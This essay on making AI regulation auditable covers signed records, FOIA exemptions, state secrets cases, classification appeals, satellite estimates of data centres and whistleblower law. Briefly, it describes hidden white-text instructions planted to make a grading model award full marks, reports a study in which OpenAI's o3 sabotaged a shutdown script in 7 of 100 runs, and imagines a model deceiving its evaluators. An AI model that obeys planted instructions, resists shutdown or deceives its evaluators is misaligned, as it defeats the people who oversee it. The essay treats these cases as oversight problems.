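If all 12 proofs are valid and nobody has colluded, they show that the regulator met its 30-day deadline. The regulator could still have approved every model after five minutes' thought, and the proofs would not show whether the 30-day limit was sensible or the decisions were right.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) is unusually clear about this limit. Its proposal is for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications. The agency wants to hide its scoring criteria so that applicants can't tailor their applications to the model. Applicants want to know that the agency used the declared model and criteria to score the application they sent.

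Under the proposed system, the agency first signs a public list of hashes for the approved model, criteria, instructions and software. When an application arrives, the system hashes the original file, removes hidden content, such as white text with instructions to award full marks, and keeps a report of anything suspicious. The model runs under Confidential Computing, and the chip signs a statement of which software and criteria it loaded. The chip also signs the scores, together with the hashes of the original and cleaned files. The signed bundle goes into a log that exposes later changes. An auditor can compare the bundle with the approved list without seeing the model's weights. A human panel makes the final decision.

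The same design would suit an AI regulator that used one model to grade another's answers. The regulator could prove that it used the same grader and pass mark for all 12 laboratories. Protection against hidden instructions may matter even more in this case, because the model under test writes the text that the grader reads and could try to influence its own score.

Bicakci says the signed bundle would not prove that the model is accurate or unbiased, that the criteria are good, or that the hardware is free of undisclosed flaws. An agency that maintained its own approved list would have a conflict of interest, so Bicakci prefers an independent custodian. The system is a design without performance tests. It relies on hardware because zero-knowledge proofs still require far too much computation for large language models.

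### Judging whether decisions were sound

Outsiders need the regulator's reasons to judge a decision. For each review, the regulator should record which risks it considered, what evidence it relied on, which alternatives it rejected and whether any of its experts disagreed. If it commits to these reasons on the day of the decision, it can't replace them with better ones after something has gone wrong. A cleared auditor could read them immediately, and the public could read them when the files are made public.

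A regulator's reasons can be persuasive but wrong, so somebody should also compare its decisions with what happened later. The regulator could include a forecast in each closing record, such as a 5% chance that the model will contribute to a serious incident within a year. But 12 reviews provide little evidence about rare events. If the risks were independent, the chance of a year with no incidents would be 54% if the true risk were 5% per model, and 14% if it were 15%. A year without incidents would therefore be little evidence of the regulator's good judgement. Refusals are even harder to assess, since nobody finds out what the model would have done if released.

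More frequent events would make a better test. The regulator could forecast whether, within three months of a model's release, outside researchers will find a dangerous capability that the regulator's tests missed. It could then compare these forecasts with the results every year.

Where the regulator uses AI itself, its written reasons may not explain much, because nobody can yet fully reconstruct how a large model reached its answer. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes a new kind of record for this situation as part of a "scrutable state", one that courts, Congress and the public can understand. US agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". For any system an agency relies on in making rules or deciding cases, Caputo would require a Model and System Dossier. It would cover:

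- what the system does, and how much discretion human reviewers have and actually use
- where its data came from
- how well it performs, including for different groups of people
- how the agency tested it for failures and will monitor it
- what changed in each version, and which officials are responsible
- what a vendor's trade secrets prevent the agency from disclosing

The dossier would be part of a decision's official record, so a company or citizen could challenge the decision in court by pointing to a gap in the dossier. This would give the dossier more force than the short inventory entries that agencies now file each year.

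Caputo would also treat a large enough change to an AI system as a change to the rule the system applies. If the regulator replaced its grader in June and the new grader would have failed three models that passed in March, the regulator would have to go through a formal process instead of quietly installing the update. A commitment to each version of the grader would help outsiders detect the change.

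A third part of the proposal, "deference to audit", would have courts give weight to an agency's use of AI if the agency had audited the system against set standards. Judges could then rely on specialists instead of trying to evaluate a model themselves. But the court would mostly check whether the agency had followed the right audit procedure, so it could still approve a bad system because of a poor standard or a friendly auditor.

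Keeping more records also takes more work. Caputo describes how US regulators took three years to change one number in an air-quality standard, processing 700,000 comments and writing a 200-page introduction. A regulator with 30 days per model doesn't have time for a process like that. Caputo proposes requiring less documentation for low-stakes systems and reusing evaluations. One dossier on the grader could then serve all 12 reviews. The officials would still have to write separate reasons whenever they overruled the grader, because a dossier on the software would not cover their own judgement.

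## Testing a government's or company's claim of secrecy

A regulator that has recorded its reasons may still refuse to release them, claiming that they contain national security information or a company's trade secrets. Outsiders can't easily dispute that claim without reading the file. FOIA gives them a way to challenge such refusals. AI oversight could borrow most of FOIA's procedure, but would need to carry it out much faster than happens under FOIA now.

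### How to challenge a refusal

The requester describes the records to the agency, which normally has 20 working days to answer. If the agency withholds anything, it must name one of the nine exemptions. The requester can appeal within the agency and then sue. In court, the judge decides the matter afresh and may read the records in private, and the agency must justify its refusal (the statute, reprinted by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as *§ 552. Public information; agency rules, opinions, orders, records, and proceedings*).

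The Vaughn index lets the requester contest an agency's withholding without seeing the records. It is named after *Vaughn v. Rosen*, a 1973 case in which an appeals court objected that only the agency knew what it was withholding. A requester would learn almost nothing from an entry reading "seven-page memo, Exemption 5". A better one might read "memo of May 3 from the chief evaluator to the director; pages 1–4 summarise test results, pages 5–7 recommend a decision". Agencies must release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, so the requester could ask for the first four pages. The judge could then read the memo to see whether the results can be separated from the advice.

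In *EPA v. Mink* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed an order telling a trial judge to look through classified documents for parts the government could release. Congress changed the law the following year to let judges inspect classified records. The Court also held in *Mink* that a judge need not automatically inspect records of internal deliberation, because the agency may be able to justify its refusal in other ways. Judges still often decide cases using only the agency's index of withheld records and officials' sworn statements.

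### Four grounds for withholding AI records

Officials can use Exemption 1 only if they followed the president's order on national security secrets. The order forbids classifying information to hide lawbreaking or mistakes, prevent embarrassment or "restrain competition". If officials classified the criteria for early access to a model, a small laboratory might argue that they did so to protect large ones, but it would struggle to prove that motive.

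The guides that officials use to decide what to classify are often poor. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification across the US government, reviewed nine guides from the Commerce Department, the State Department and the military research agency DARPA, and found deficiencies in eight (*Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States*, 2025). Three guides either gave no specific reasons for classification or left too much of the decision to the reader.

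When an agency relies on another statute to withhold a record under Exemption 3, the requester can dispute whether that statute covers the record, but usually not whether release would do harm. A short confidentiality clause in an AI law could therefore remove the most useful argument against secrecy, which is that release would be harmless.

Exemption 5 of the US Freedom of Information Act lets officials give candid advice in private, but it generally doesn't cover policies the agency has adopted or facts it can separate from the advice. A regulator could use it to withhold a memo on whether to set a test's pass mark at 70 or 80, but not the mark it chose. Since 2016, the exemption also hasn't covered deliberations more than 25 years old.

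Exemption 4, for trade secrets and other confidential business information, has become much easier to use since 2019.

### Argus Leader and business information

For decades, appeals courts protected most business information under Exemption 4 only if its release would cause "substantial competitive harm", according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Supreme Court Invalidates the Requirement to Show “Substantial Competitive Harm”* (2019). The rule changed after the Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual shops took in food stamps, and the department refused to say. A trial judge ordered release, and the Food Marketing Institute, a grocers' association, stepped in to appeal. The appeals court sided with the newspaper because the shops would not suffer substantial competitive harm, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Food Marketing Institute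 v. Argus Leader Media*.

The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three. The Justice Department's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) gives the new test, under which information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. Three justices dissented in part, according to Willamette Law Online's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Justice Breyer, writing for them, would also have required genuine harm to the business.

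An AI laboratory and its regulator can therefore largely decide between themselves what the public may see. If the laboratory always keeps its safety test results private and the regulator promises to do the same, FOIA may not reach the results even if no rival could profit from them. The 2016 amendments to FOIA may restore part of the old test, because they generally require an agency to foresee some harm from release before it withholds material. But agencies can argue that a separate criminal law on trade secrets forbids them to release such material.

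A regulator could limit the problem by announcing in advance that it will not promise confidentiality for certain facts, such as the date and outcome of each review. The Supreme Court left open whether information can be confidential without such a promise, so Congress would do better to list those facts in a statute.

### The case for deference

Judges have good reasons to give weight to officials' views on security. Officials usually know more than judges about what an adversary already has and is looking for. A judge can also order information released later if withholding it was a mistake, but can't make it secret again once it has been released.

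The more difficult argument is that harmless pieces of information can be harmful in combination. The Supreme Court accepted it in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), and the Third Circuit's *Herring v. United States of America* (2005) quotes its reasoning that pieces of data may help a foreign intelligence service even when no single piece is obviously important. The same problem could easily arise for an AI regulator that publishes how many questions it put to a model, the average length of the answers, and the chip-hours the test used. None of these figures looks sensitive, but a rival could combine them to estimate the computing power used per answer, and from that the model's rough size.

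This argument could be made about almost any fact, because almost any fact could be part of some larger picture. A judge can test it by asking the agency, in private if necessary, to name the other pieces and describe the picture they would form. In the example, the regulator could do so in a sentence and solve the problem by withholding only the chip-hours. An agency that can't describe the picture even to a judge in private has a much weaker claim.

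### The secret report in Reynolds

On October 6, 1948, a B-29 bomber carrying secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed at Waycross, Georgia. The widows of three civilian engineers sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force said it could not release the report without "seriously hampering national security", and offered to let the widows question the surviving crew instead. The trial judge ordered the government to show him the report in private. When the government refused, he treated its negligence as established and awarded damages. An appeals court upheld the decision.

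In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled, without looking at the report, that the Air Force could keep it secret because there was a reasonable possibility that it involved military secrets. The Court also held it against the widows that they had refused to question the crew. The decision established the modern state secrets privilege, which applies to evidence in lawsuits and is separate from FOIA. The widows settled for a total of $170,000, or 75% of the original award, according to the ABA Journal's *A state secrets doctrine is born on March 9, 1953*.

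The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and one engineer's daughter found it through an internet search in 2000. *Examining the State Secrets Privilege*, congressional testimony by Louis Fisher, a constitutional specialist at the Library of Congress, concludes that the report contained no state secrets. It dealt with the cause of the crash, which was not the secret equipment. ABA Journal's *Problems and Genesis of State Secrets Privilege Detailed in Book* says the report did contain information indicating negligence, which the widows had needed to prove.

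The families went back to court, alleging fraud, and lost. The Third Circuit held in 2005 that the Air Force's claim was not perjury, because it could reasonably be read as covering the workings of the B-29. That ruling did not establish that the secrecy was justified. The court also mentioned three details that might have interested a Soviet spy: the name of the squadron, the need for an aircraft that could drop bombs, and the need to fly at 20,000 feet or above. Fisher replies that the Air Force could have blacked out all three and handed over the rest. This seems right, and a judge who had read the report could have ordered the Air Force to do so in 1950.

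### How often the appeals panel overturns agencies

*Reynolds* is one case, and critics of secrecy naturally pick the worst ones. The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which President Clinton created in 1995, provides better statistics. Anyone can ask an agency to review whether a particular document still needs to be classified. If the agency refuses or misses its deadline, the requester can appeal to the panel, whose decisions bind the whole government unless the president overrules them.

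The table combines figures from the National Archives' *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019) with those in ISOO's annual report.

| Period | Documents decided | Released in full | Released in part | Secrecy upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2019 | 3,168 | 32% | 43% | 25% |
| Fiscal year 2019 | 88 | 25% | 28% | 47% |
| Fiscal year 2024 | 33 | 61% | 18% | 21% |

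In its first 24 years, the panel released at least part of three out of four documents it reviewed. Its members come from the Defense, State and Justice Departments, the National Archives, the office of the director of national intelligence and the White House, and the CIA joins them for its own documents. The release rate is more significant because these members are not natural opponents of secrecy.

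Requesters choose appeals they expect to win, so their success rate does not mean that three-quarters of classified documents should be public. LLRX's *Unlocking History* reports that a small group of researchers dominates the appeals. Between 2015 and 2019, the three most successful requesters got at least part of 363 documents out of 412. Many of the documents are also decades old, so officials may have been right to classify them at the time. People with security clearances, who can challenge classifications from the inside, succeed much less often. Unredacted's *The FY 2010 ISOO Report to the President* (2011) counted 722 formal challenges in one year, of which 16% succeeded.

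The panel is also slow. In fiscal 2024 it decided 14 appeals and had about 1,200 waiting. At that rate it would need more than 80 years to decide them all, though it closes some appeals without a decision. More than half of the cases reached the panel because an agency missed a deadline, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

New procedures from August 2026 should help. The panel will look for cases that can settle many similar appeals at once, and ISOO (2026) requires agencies to update their classification guides to match the panel's rulings. The panel can also send an undecided case back to the agency, but an agency that has already missed its one-year deadline then gets another year.

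### FOIA's delays

Agencies received a record 1,707,197 FOIA requests in fiscal 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to the Justice Department's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026). The equivalent of 4,823 full-time staff handled them, down from 5,628. By the end of the year 339,671 requests were overdue, up 27%. The backlog of appeals within agencies more than doubled, to 11,652.

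A simple FOIA request took an average of 49 days and an appeal took 94, so a requester who went through both would have waited an average of 143 days before going to court. In that time, a regulator with a 30-day limit could review four models one after another. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, by the FOIA litigator Adam Marshall, reports that simple requests to the Education Department took 171 days on average. Marshall writes that many reporters now use FOIA only for book-length projects.

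The Brechner Freedom of Information Project's *FOIA requests, denials, backlogs, delays, costs surge in FY 2024* reports that agencies fully granted 16% of requests in 2023 and 12% in 2024. The rate fell to 9.5% in 2025. These figures make outright refusal look more common than it is, because many requests fail for other reasons, such as the agency having no matching records. Among requests that agencies considered on their merits in 2025, they released all the records in 19%, some in 75% and none in 6%.

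These averages are weak evidence about AI records. The Department of Homeland Security received 60% of all requests, and the exemptions agencies cited most often protect personal privacy and police methods. The four exemptions that matter most for AI made up about 14% of citations, and the exemption for classified information made up only 0.2%. A request for a secret AI policy is probably harder than the average request, so the averages are likely to be optimistic for such requests.

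Some agencies are reducing their backlogs by asking people whether they still want their requests processed. In August 2025 the Energy Department told everyone with a request from before October 2024 to email if they were still interested, as Federal News Network's *Veterans Affairs sets new record for disability and pension claims processing* (2025) reported. People who missed the notice could lose their place. When the classification panel asked its appellants the same question some years ago, none of them wanted to withdraw.

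AI could speed up the work. By June 2024 the State Department had used it to help review 450,000 diplomatic cables for declassification. Marshall considers AI low-risk for sorting documents and answering routine questions, but much more dangerous for the decisions at the core of FOIA. Oversight of AI adds a conflict of interest, since an agency might use a laboratory's model to decide which records about that laboratory to withhold.

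### Five design choices

The burden of proof matters most when a judge is unsure. FOIA puts it on the agency, while the *Reynolds* standard of a "reasonable possibility" lets the government win most doubtful cases. A regime for AI should follow FOIA and require a specific account of the harm disclosure would cause. Fisher would also bar the use of the state secrets privilege to shield illegal conduct. That rule is sensible, but applying it still requires someone to read the secret material and check for illegal conduct.

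An expiry date makes the holder of a secret justify keeping it longer, but American expiry dates come far too late for AI. Classified records normally become public after 25 years, with exceptions that can last 50 or 75, while an AI test or training method may be obsolete within two or three years. Expiry also has to be automatic. According to Unredacted, some records stayed closed after the declassification date printed on them because a researcher still had to ask for a review.

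Security-cleared advocates are lawyers who can see secret evidence withheld from the other side and argue against the government. Britain has used them since the late 1990s, mainly in immigration and terrorism cases, and the American surveillance court can appoint outside lawyers for a similar purpose. They would be particularly useful against the fragments argument, because they could challenge, piece by piece, the picture that the fragments supposedly form. After seeing the evidence, however, they usually can't discuss it with the person they represent, who may be the only one able to spot an error.

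An independent reviewer costs less than a court and can build up expertise, but it needs the power to order release. FOIA's federal ombudsman, OGIS, received more than 6,000 requests for help in fiscal 2025 (*The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026), but it can only mediate. The classification panel can overrule agencies, and it often disagrees with their original decisions even though its members are insiders. A reviewer of secrecy claims about AI would need the panel's powers, outside members, and enough staff to answer in weeks.

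Each secret would have a public summary giving its date, general subject, legal ground and expiry date, but not its contents. Intelligence agencies already publish totals, such as the yearly surveillance statistics that began in 2014 and continue in ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding National Security Authorities Calendar Year 2025*. Individual summaries would be more useful than totals because a requester could challenge a particular entry. They would be impossible where the existence of a record is itself secret. In 2026 the classification panel upheld two CIA refusals to confirm or deny that records existed (ISOO, *ISCAP Appeals 2015-053, 2012-132, & 2013-026*, 2026). A reviewer could still publish the number of such cases.

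If a new AI regulator could adopt only two of the five, an independent reviewer and automatic expiry would probably do the most good, because neither depends on an outsider with the money to sue.

### Checking a random sample of secrets

All the evidence on over-claiming so far comes from records that somebody chose to challenge. The Federation of American Scientists' *ISOO Reports Nine Percent Drop* noted two decades ago that nobody could measure what share of classification was illegitimate. A reviewer with full access could estimate that share by checking a random sample of withheld records.

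Suppose an AI regulator has wrongly withheld 5% of its secret records, and a reviewer picks records from the archive at random. Each pick has a 95% chance of being properly secret. The chance that 59 picks are all properly secret is 0.95 to the power of 59, or about 5%, so the reviewer has about a 95% chance of picking at least one wrongly withheld record. The sample size needed hardly depends on the size of the archive, so 59 records are enough for an archive of 5,000 or 5 million.

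This assumes that the reviewer recognises the error when reading the record. A reviewer who notices only half of the errors has about a 78% chance of finding one, and needs to read 119 records to raise that chance to 95%. Recognition is likely to be the weak point in practice, because a regulator can defend nearly any record with the fragments argument. Two reviewers could read the same records separately, and the number of errors that only one of them noticed would roughly indicate how many both had missed.

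Finding no errors in a sample of 59 would be decent evidence that the error rate is below 5%, but the sample could easily miss a rate of 1%. A single error would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 9%, but it would justify a larger sample.

The reviewer has to draw the sample from a complete list, and the regulator must not know in advance which records will be chosen. If officials leave a record off the list, it can't be sampled, which is another reason to log records with cryptographic commitments when officials create them. Sampling is unnecessary for a small set. For example, a reviewer could read all 30 records on the federal review framework that the White House cyber office withheld.

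### Applying the same tests to a company

A company that claims a trade secret seeks much the same treatment as a government that classifies a document, and a reviewer can ask both similar questions.

| Question | Government secret | Company trade secret |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to prove the claim? | The agency | The company, through someone who knows the technical work |
| What harm counts? | Specific damage to security | A rival gaining a commercial advantage |
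| What does not count? | Embarrassment, or hiding a mistake | Bad publicity, or customers learning of a defect |
| Is it already known? | Check official statements and earlier releases | Check research papers, patents and released models |
| When should it expire? | On a fixed date, unless the agency renews the claim | On a fixed date, or sooner if a rival publishes the method |

For example, a company might send its regulator a 40-page report on a new model and mark every page confidential. Six pages describe how it trained the model, and its claim to secrecy is strong for these because a rival could copy the method. Another 14 pages list test questions about biological weapons. These should stay secret for security reasons, so an expiry date suited to commercial secrets would be wrong for them. The company could release most of the 12 pages of results, unless rivals could learn something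 about the method from the numbers. The last eight pages describe how the model deceived its evaluators. The company might lose customers by publishing these, but only because customers would know more about the product.

Under *Argus Leader*, the company might be able to keep all 40 pages from a FOIA requester. It would need to show that it always treats such reports as private and that the regulator promised to keep them private. If legislators wanted the public to see the last 20 pages, they would have to say so in the law.

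Companies have reason to worry about rivals, who can file FOIA requests like anyone else. That supports keeping real trade secrets from the public, but it is a poor reason to keep them from the regulator, which the law can bind to confidentiality, as the EU does. A regulator also should not be able to cite a company's secrets to withhold its own decisions. A customer's name may be the company's confidential information, but if officials approve that customer for early access to a model, the approval is a government decision.

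Sampling would also work for companies. If a large developer's published documents contain 600 redacted passages, the auditor that Illinois will require from 2028 could check a random 59 against the originals and report how many redactions were unjustified. This would give readers some idea of how far to trust the other 541 without the company having to disclose any secrets to the public.

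## Letting the public observe developers and governments directly

An auditor who samples withheld records still needs the institution to keep them and provide access to them. But outsiders can learn some things about AI without anyone's permission. Large data centres are visible in satellite images, anyone with an account can test a model that is on sale, and employees sometimes report what they have seen.

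### From a satellite picture to a number of chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group estimates the power and computing capacity of large AI data centres. AI chips give off so much heat that most large sites need cooling equipment outside the building. In an image where each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less, an analyst can count the cooling units and the fans on each. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit of a given type and size can remove. Nearly all the electricity that computers use becomes heat, so a site's total cooling capacity gives a rough figure for its power. An analyst who knows or can guess the type of chip can then estimate how many there are.

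Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* applies the method to a Texas site where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Pictures show eight buildings and rows of chillers with 24 fans each. Six estimates, based on cooling, chips and direct reports, put one building's total power between 139 and 190 megawatts (MW), and Epoch AI settled on 147. After cooling and other overheads, about 103 MW is left for the computing equipment. The first building probably holds about 50,000 Nvidia chips, so each chip and its share of the servers and network uses about 2 kilowatts. Each chip does the work of roughly 2.5 H100s, the older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit, so the building is equivalent to about 127,000 H100s. All eight buildings come to 824 MW for computing equipment and about 1.02 million H100s.

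Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Abilene, that would be a range of about 590 to 1,150 MW. The uncertainty is probably smaller because Crusoe, the company developing the site, reported the figure of 103 MW per building. In September 2026 an Oracle executive said that six of the buildings represented 618 MW, which is six times 103. This match shows that the two companies use the same number, but it is not an independent check on the pictures.

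The figures in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and *Google Omaha* show that a mistake about the chips can matter more than a mistake about the fans.

| Site | Power for computing | Capacity in H100s | H100s per MW | A weak point in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | about 1,240 | Power per building comes from a company |
| Omaha, Nebraska | 237 MW | 199,000 | about 840 | The mix of Google chips is inferred |
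| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 170 MW | 81,000 | about 480 | Operation is inferred from blurred fans, water vapour and parked cars |

If analysts had assumed that Horinger used the same chips as Abilene, they would have overestimated its capacity by a factor of about 2.6. They can also misidentify cooling equipment, as Epoch AI did when it mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Even a correct estimate of cooling capacity can overstate computing power. For one Omaha building, the model's estimate of 210.5 MW of cooling capacity almost exactly matched a permit, but Epoch AI lists only 79 MW of computing power per building there, perhaps because Google installed spare cooling.

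### Checking what companies say about their sites

Satellite images are most useful for checking a specific claim. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but its original promise to open by September 2025 was unrealistic.

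xAI had permits for 15 gas turbines at its site in Memphis, Tennessee. In April 2025, photographs taken from a hired plane showed 35. After residents complained, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite picture from October shows 12. This worked because residents could compare the photographs with a published permit and complain to someone with power over it. Without the permit, the photographs would not have been evidence of a violation.

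Pictures show far less about what happens inside. Abilene would look the same from above whether OpenAI was training a new model or answering customers' questions. Rental deals are often secret, so analysts may not know who uses a site or how much of it they use. Thermal cameras might help show whether a building is running. A satellite launched in March 2026 can record heat at up to 3.5 metres per pixel, but the Federation of American Scientists treats thermal monitoring as a subject for future research.

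Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. The database mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, so the rest isn't necessarily hidden. But many sites below 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing power, and nobody could guarantee to a treaty partner that satellites would find them all.

### Government sites and the missing images

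The same method could work on a government data centre, since its chips would need cooling too. But the Abilene estimate also relies on permits, company announcements and an earnings call, and a secret agency would publish little information of this kind. Analysts would have to guess which chips the agency used, and they could not see whether it was renting part of a commercial site. They might estimate a military cluster's power decently, but would estimate its computing capacity much less accurately.

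Outsiders have studied military sites successfully. In May 2026 a Washington Post investigation found that Iranian strikes on 15 American military sites in the Gulf had damaged at least 228 structures and other items, far more than the government had acknowledged. Kelevitch (2026), in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*, describes how reporters located 128 pictures released by Iranian state-affiliated media and checked 109 of them against free European satellite images. They started from Iranian pictures because recent American ones were unavailable.

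The shortage began on March 6, when Planet Labs, an American satellite company, put a four-day hold on new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones. It extended the hold to 14 days and then made it indefinite. Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do the same. In July Planet restored images of nearly 800 places in Iran, according to InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site citing the BBC. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), which summarises a New York Times opinion piece, says the restrictions also reached Gaza and southern Lebanon.

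American satellite companies have needed a federal licence since 1992, and the licence lets the government order them to withhold images for national security. Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that the government has never formally used this power. Since 2020, any order has had to cover the smallest area and shortest period necessary. The government can avoid those limits by making a voluntary request, which companies would find hard to refuse because the government is their largest customer. The White House's voluntary review of AI models puts developers in a similar position.

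Planet's first hold covered the Gulf states, so anyone following the Ajman site would also have lost access to Planet's new images of it. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellite were still available. At ten metres per pixel, they can show that a building has gone up but not how many fans it has.

### Citizens as treaty inspectors

Arms control specialists wanted to enlist the public to help detect violations long before anyone could buy satellite images. The physicist Leo Szilard proposed this in 1946, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), a Princeton workshop report. Joseph Rotblat, who like Szilard had worked on the atomic bomb, later called the idea "societal verification". In *Societal Verification* (1993), he argued that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons should give every citizen the right and legal duty to report violations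 to an international authority. He reasoned that inspections that were 90–95% effective might be good enough for other weapons, but a state that hid even a few nuclear bombs could blackmail the others.

Rotblat expected insiders to be the best source of information, because a secret weapons programme needs many specialists. Scientists could keep a register of their colleagues and watch for people who changed jobs without explanation or suddenly stopped publishing. A secret AI project would also need specialists, though probably fewer. A register would be less useful for AI because many researchers at AI companies already publish little, so a lack of publications would not be evidence of secret work.

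The evidence that people would report their own governments is weak. In a 1958 poll in six countries, at least half of those asked said they would, and scientists and engineers were more willing than others (84% against 69%). But all six countries were democracies, and respondents risked nothing by saying yes. Szilard later suggested a tax-free reward of a million dollars, paid by the accused government and returned if the report proved false. Rotblat worried that rewards would encourage false reports, and wanted the authority to ignore anonymous ones. Ignoring them would reduce hoaxes, but it would also exclude reports from people who had good reason to fear their government.

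Negotiators of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons considered a "Rotblat clause" to protect citizens who report violations, but did not agree on it. In practice, independent analysts do much of the monitoring, using tools such as social media and commercial satellite images, which NTI's *Redefining Societal Verification* explored in 2014.

The Princeton report warns of a "selective gaze". Most of these analysts work in the United States and Western Europe and tend to study countries their governments already suspect. Their findings then prompt more suspicion and more pictures of the same places. AI monitoring has partly avoided this, because most of the data centres in Epoch AI's database are American. One likely reason is that American local governments publish so many permits, so the more open country gets more scrutiny.

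### Whistleblowers in companies and in government

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier developers from retaliation if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report. An engineer on another team who found the same danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct.

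The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Unlike SB 53, it also protects people who go public, for instance when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. The directive leaves national security to the member states.

In the American government, whistleblower protection depends heavily on where someone works. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 lets most federal civilian staff disclose wrongdoing or serious danger, even to a journalist, as long as the information isn't classified and no statute forbids its release. The act excludes the intelligence agencies. Their staff can take an urgent concern to Congress through an inspector general, and a 2014 law forbids reprisals against them, but they generally have to rely on inspectors general and agency heads, rather than a court, to enforce it. Anyone who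 gives classified defence information to the press risks up to ten years in prison per charge under the Espionage Act, and American courts have not accepted a public-interest defence. In 2018 Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, was sentenced to more than five years in prison for sending a news site one classified report.

This difference matters for the federal review of AI models, because the NSA's director decides which models the review covers. A safety researcher who thought their company was hiding a dangerous test result could report it to California and sue if the company retaliated. An NSA analyst who thought the agency was going easy on that company could raise the concern only through classified channels, and neither of them could safely go to a newspaper.

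### Tests, incidents and promises

Anyone with an ordinary account can test a model that is on sale, without the negotiated access that METR needs for its reviews. In May 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down partway through. The researchers told o3 to allow the shutdown, but in 7 of 100 runs it sabotaged the shutdown script. Outsiders can't test a model that a company or an intelligence agency uses only internally.

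Public incident records depend on what becomes known. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm and near misses, mostly from the news. Stanford's 2025 AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than in 2023. AI may have caused more harm in 2024, or journalists may have covered it more. Failures in classified systems will usually be missing from such records.

Some trackers compare companies' promises with evidence that they kept them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on their public conduct. The average score was a little over half of the available points. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights. Some of those companies may have had good security without disclosing it, so the zeros are stronger evidence that companies disclosed nothing than that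 their security was poor.

Outsiders could track governments' promises in the same way. For example, California's emergency office must publish a yearly report on AI incidents starting in January 2027, and anyone will be able to check whether the first one appears on time.

### Does being watched change behaviour?

In Brin's imagined city, the police behave well because strangers can see them. Trials of police body cameras are the closest test of that idea, although the police control those cameras.

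The largest well-known trial took place in Washington, D.C. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019), in *A Randomized Control Trial Evaluating the Effects of Police Body-Worn Cameras*, randomly assigned about 2,200 officers to wear a camera or not. They found no detectable average effect on use of force or complaints. Officers without cameras often worked alongside officers with them, which could have hidden some of the effect. Still, a large improvement would probably have shown up in a trial of that size.

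An earlier trial in Rialto, California, had made cameras look far more effective. Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland (2015) randomly assigned shifts instead of officers, and found about twice as many uses of force on shifts without cameras. But Rialto had only 54 patrol officers, and the comparison was based on about 25 incidents. A trial of roughly 400 officers in Las Vegas also found fewer complaints and use-of-force reports among officers with cameras. Lum and colleagues (2020) reviewed 30 studies and found no consistent effect on the use of force. Complaints tended to fall, but it was unclear whether officers behaved better or people became less likely to report misconduct.

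The mixed results may partly reflect who controls the camera. Ariel and colleagues (2016) reanalyzed ten trials and found that use of force fell by 37% where officers followed the rules on recording, and rose by 71% where they chose when to record. The trials did not randomly assign officers to follow the rules, so other differences between the groups may explain some of this. But it makes sense that a camera deters less when its wearer can turn it off.

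Police departments also decide when to release official footage, but they can't easily hold back a bystander's recording. On the day George Floyd died in May 2020, the Minneapolis police described his death as a medical incident. Officers at the scene had body cameras, but the public learned what had happened from a video posted online by Darnella Frazier, a 17-year-old passer-by. The city fired four officers the next day. The video served as evidence even though being filmed didn't deter the officer kneeling on Floyd's neck, who could see people recording him and carried on.

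It's hard to randomise who films the police, so most of the evidence about citizens' recordings comes from cases like this one. These cases are a reason to value independent records even if watching the police does little to improve their average behaviour. In AI oversight, a regulator's own access logs are like body camera footage, and a signed receipt kept by the company is like a bystander's video.

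### Harassment, misreading and security

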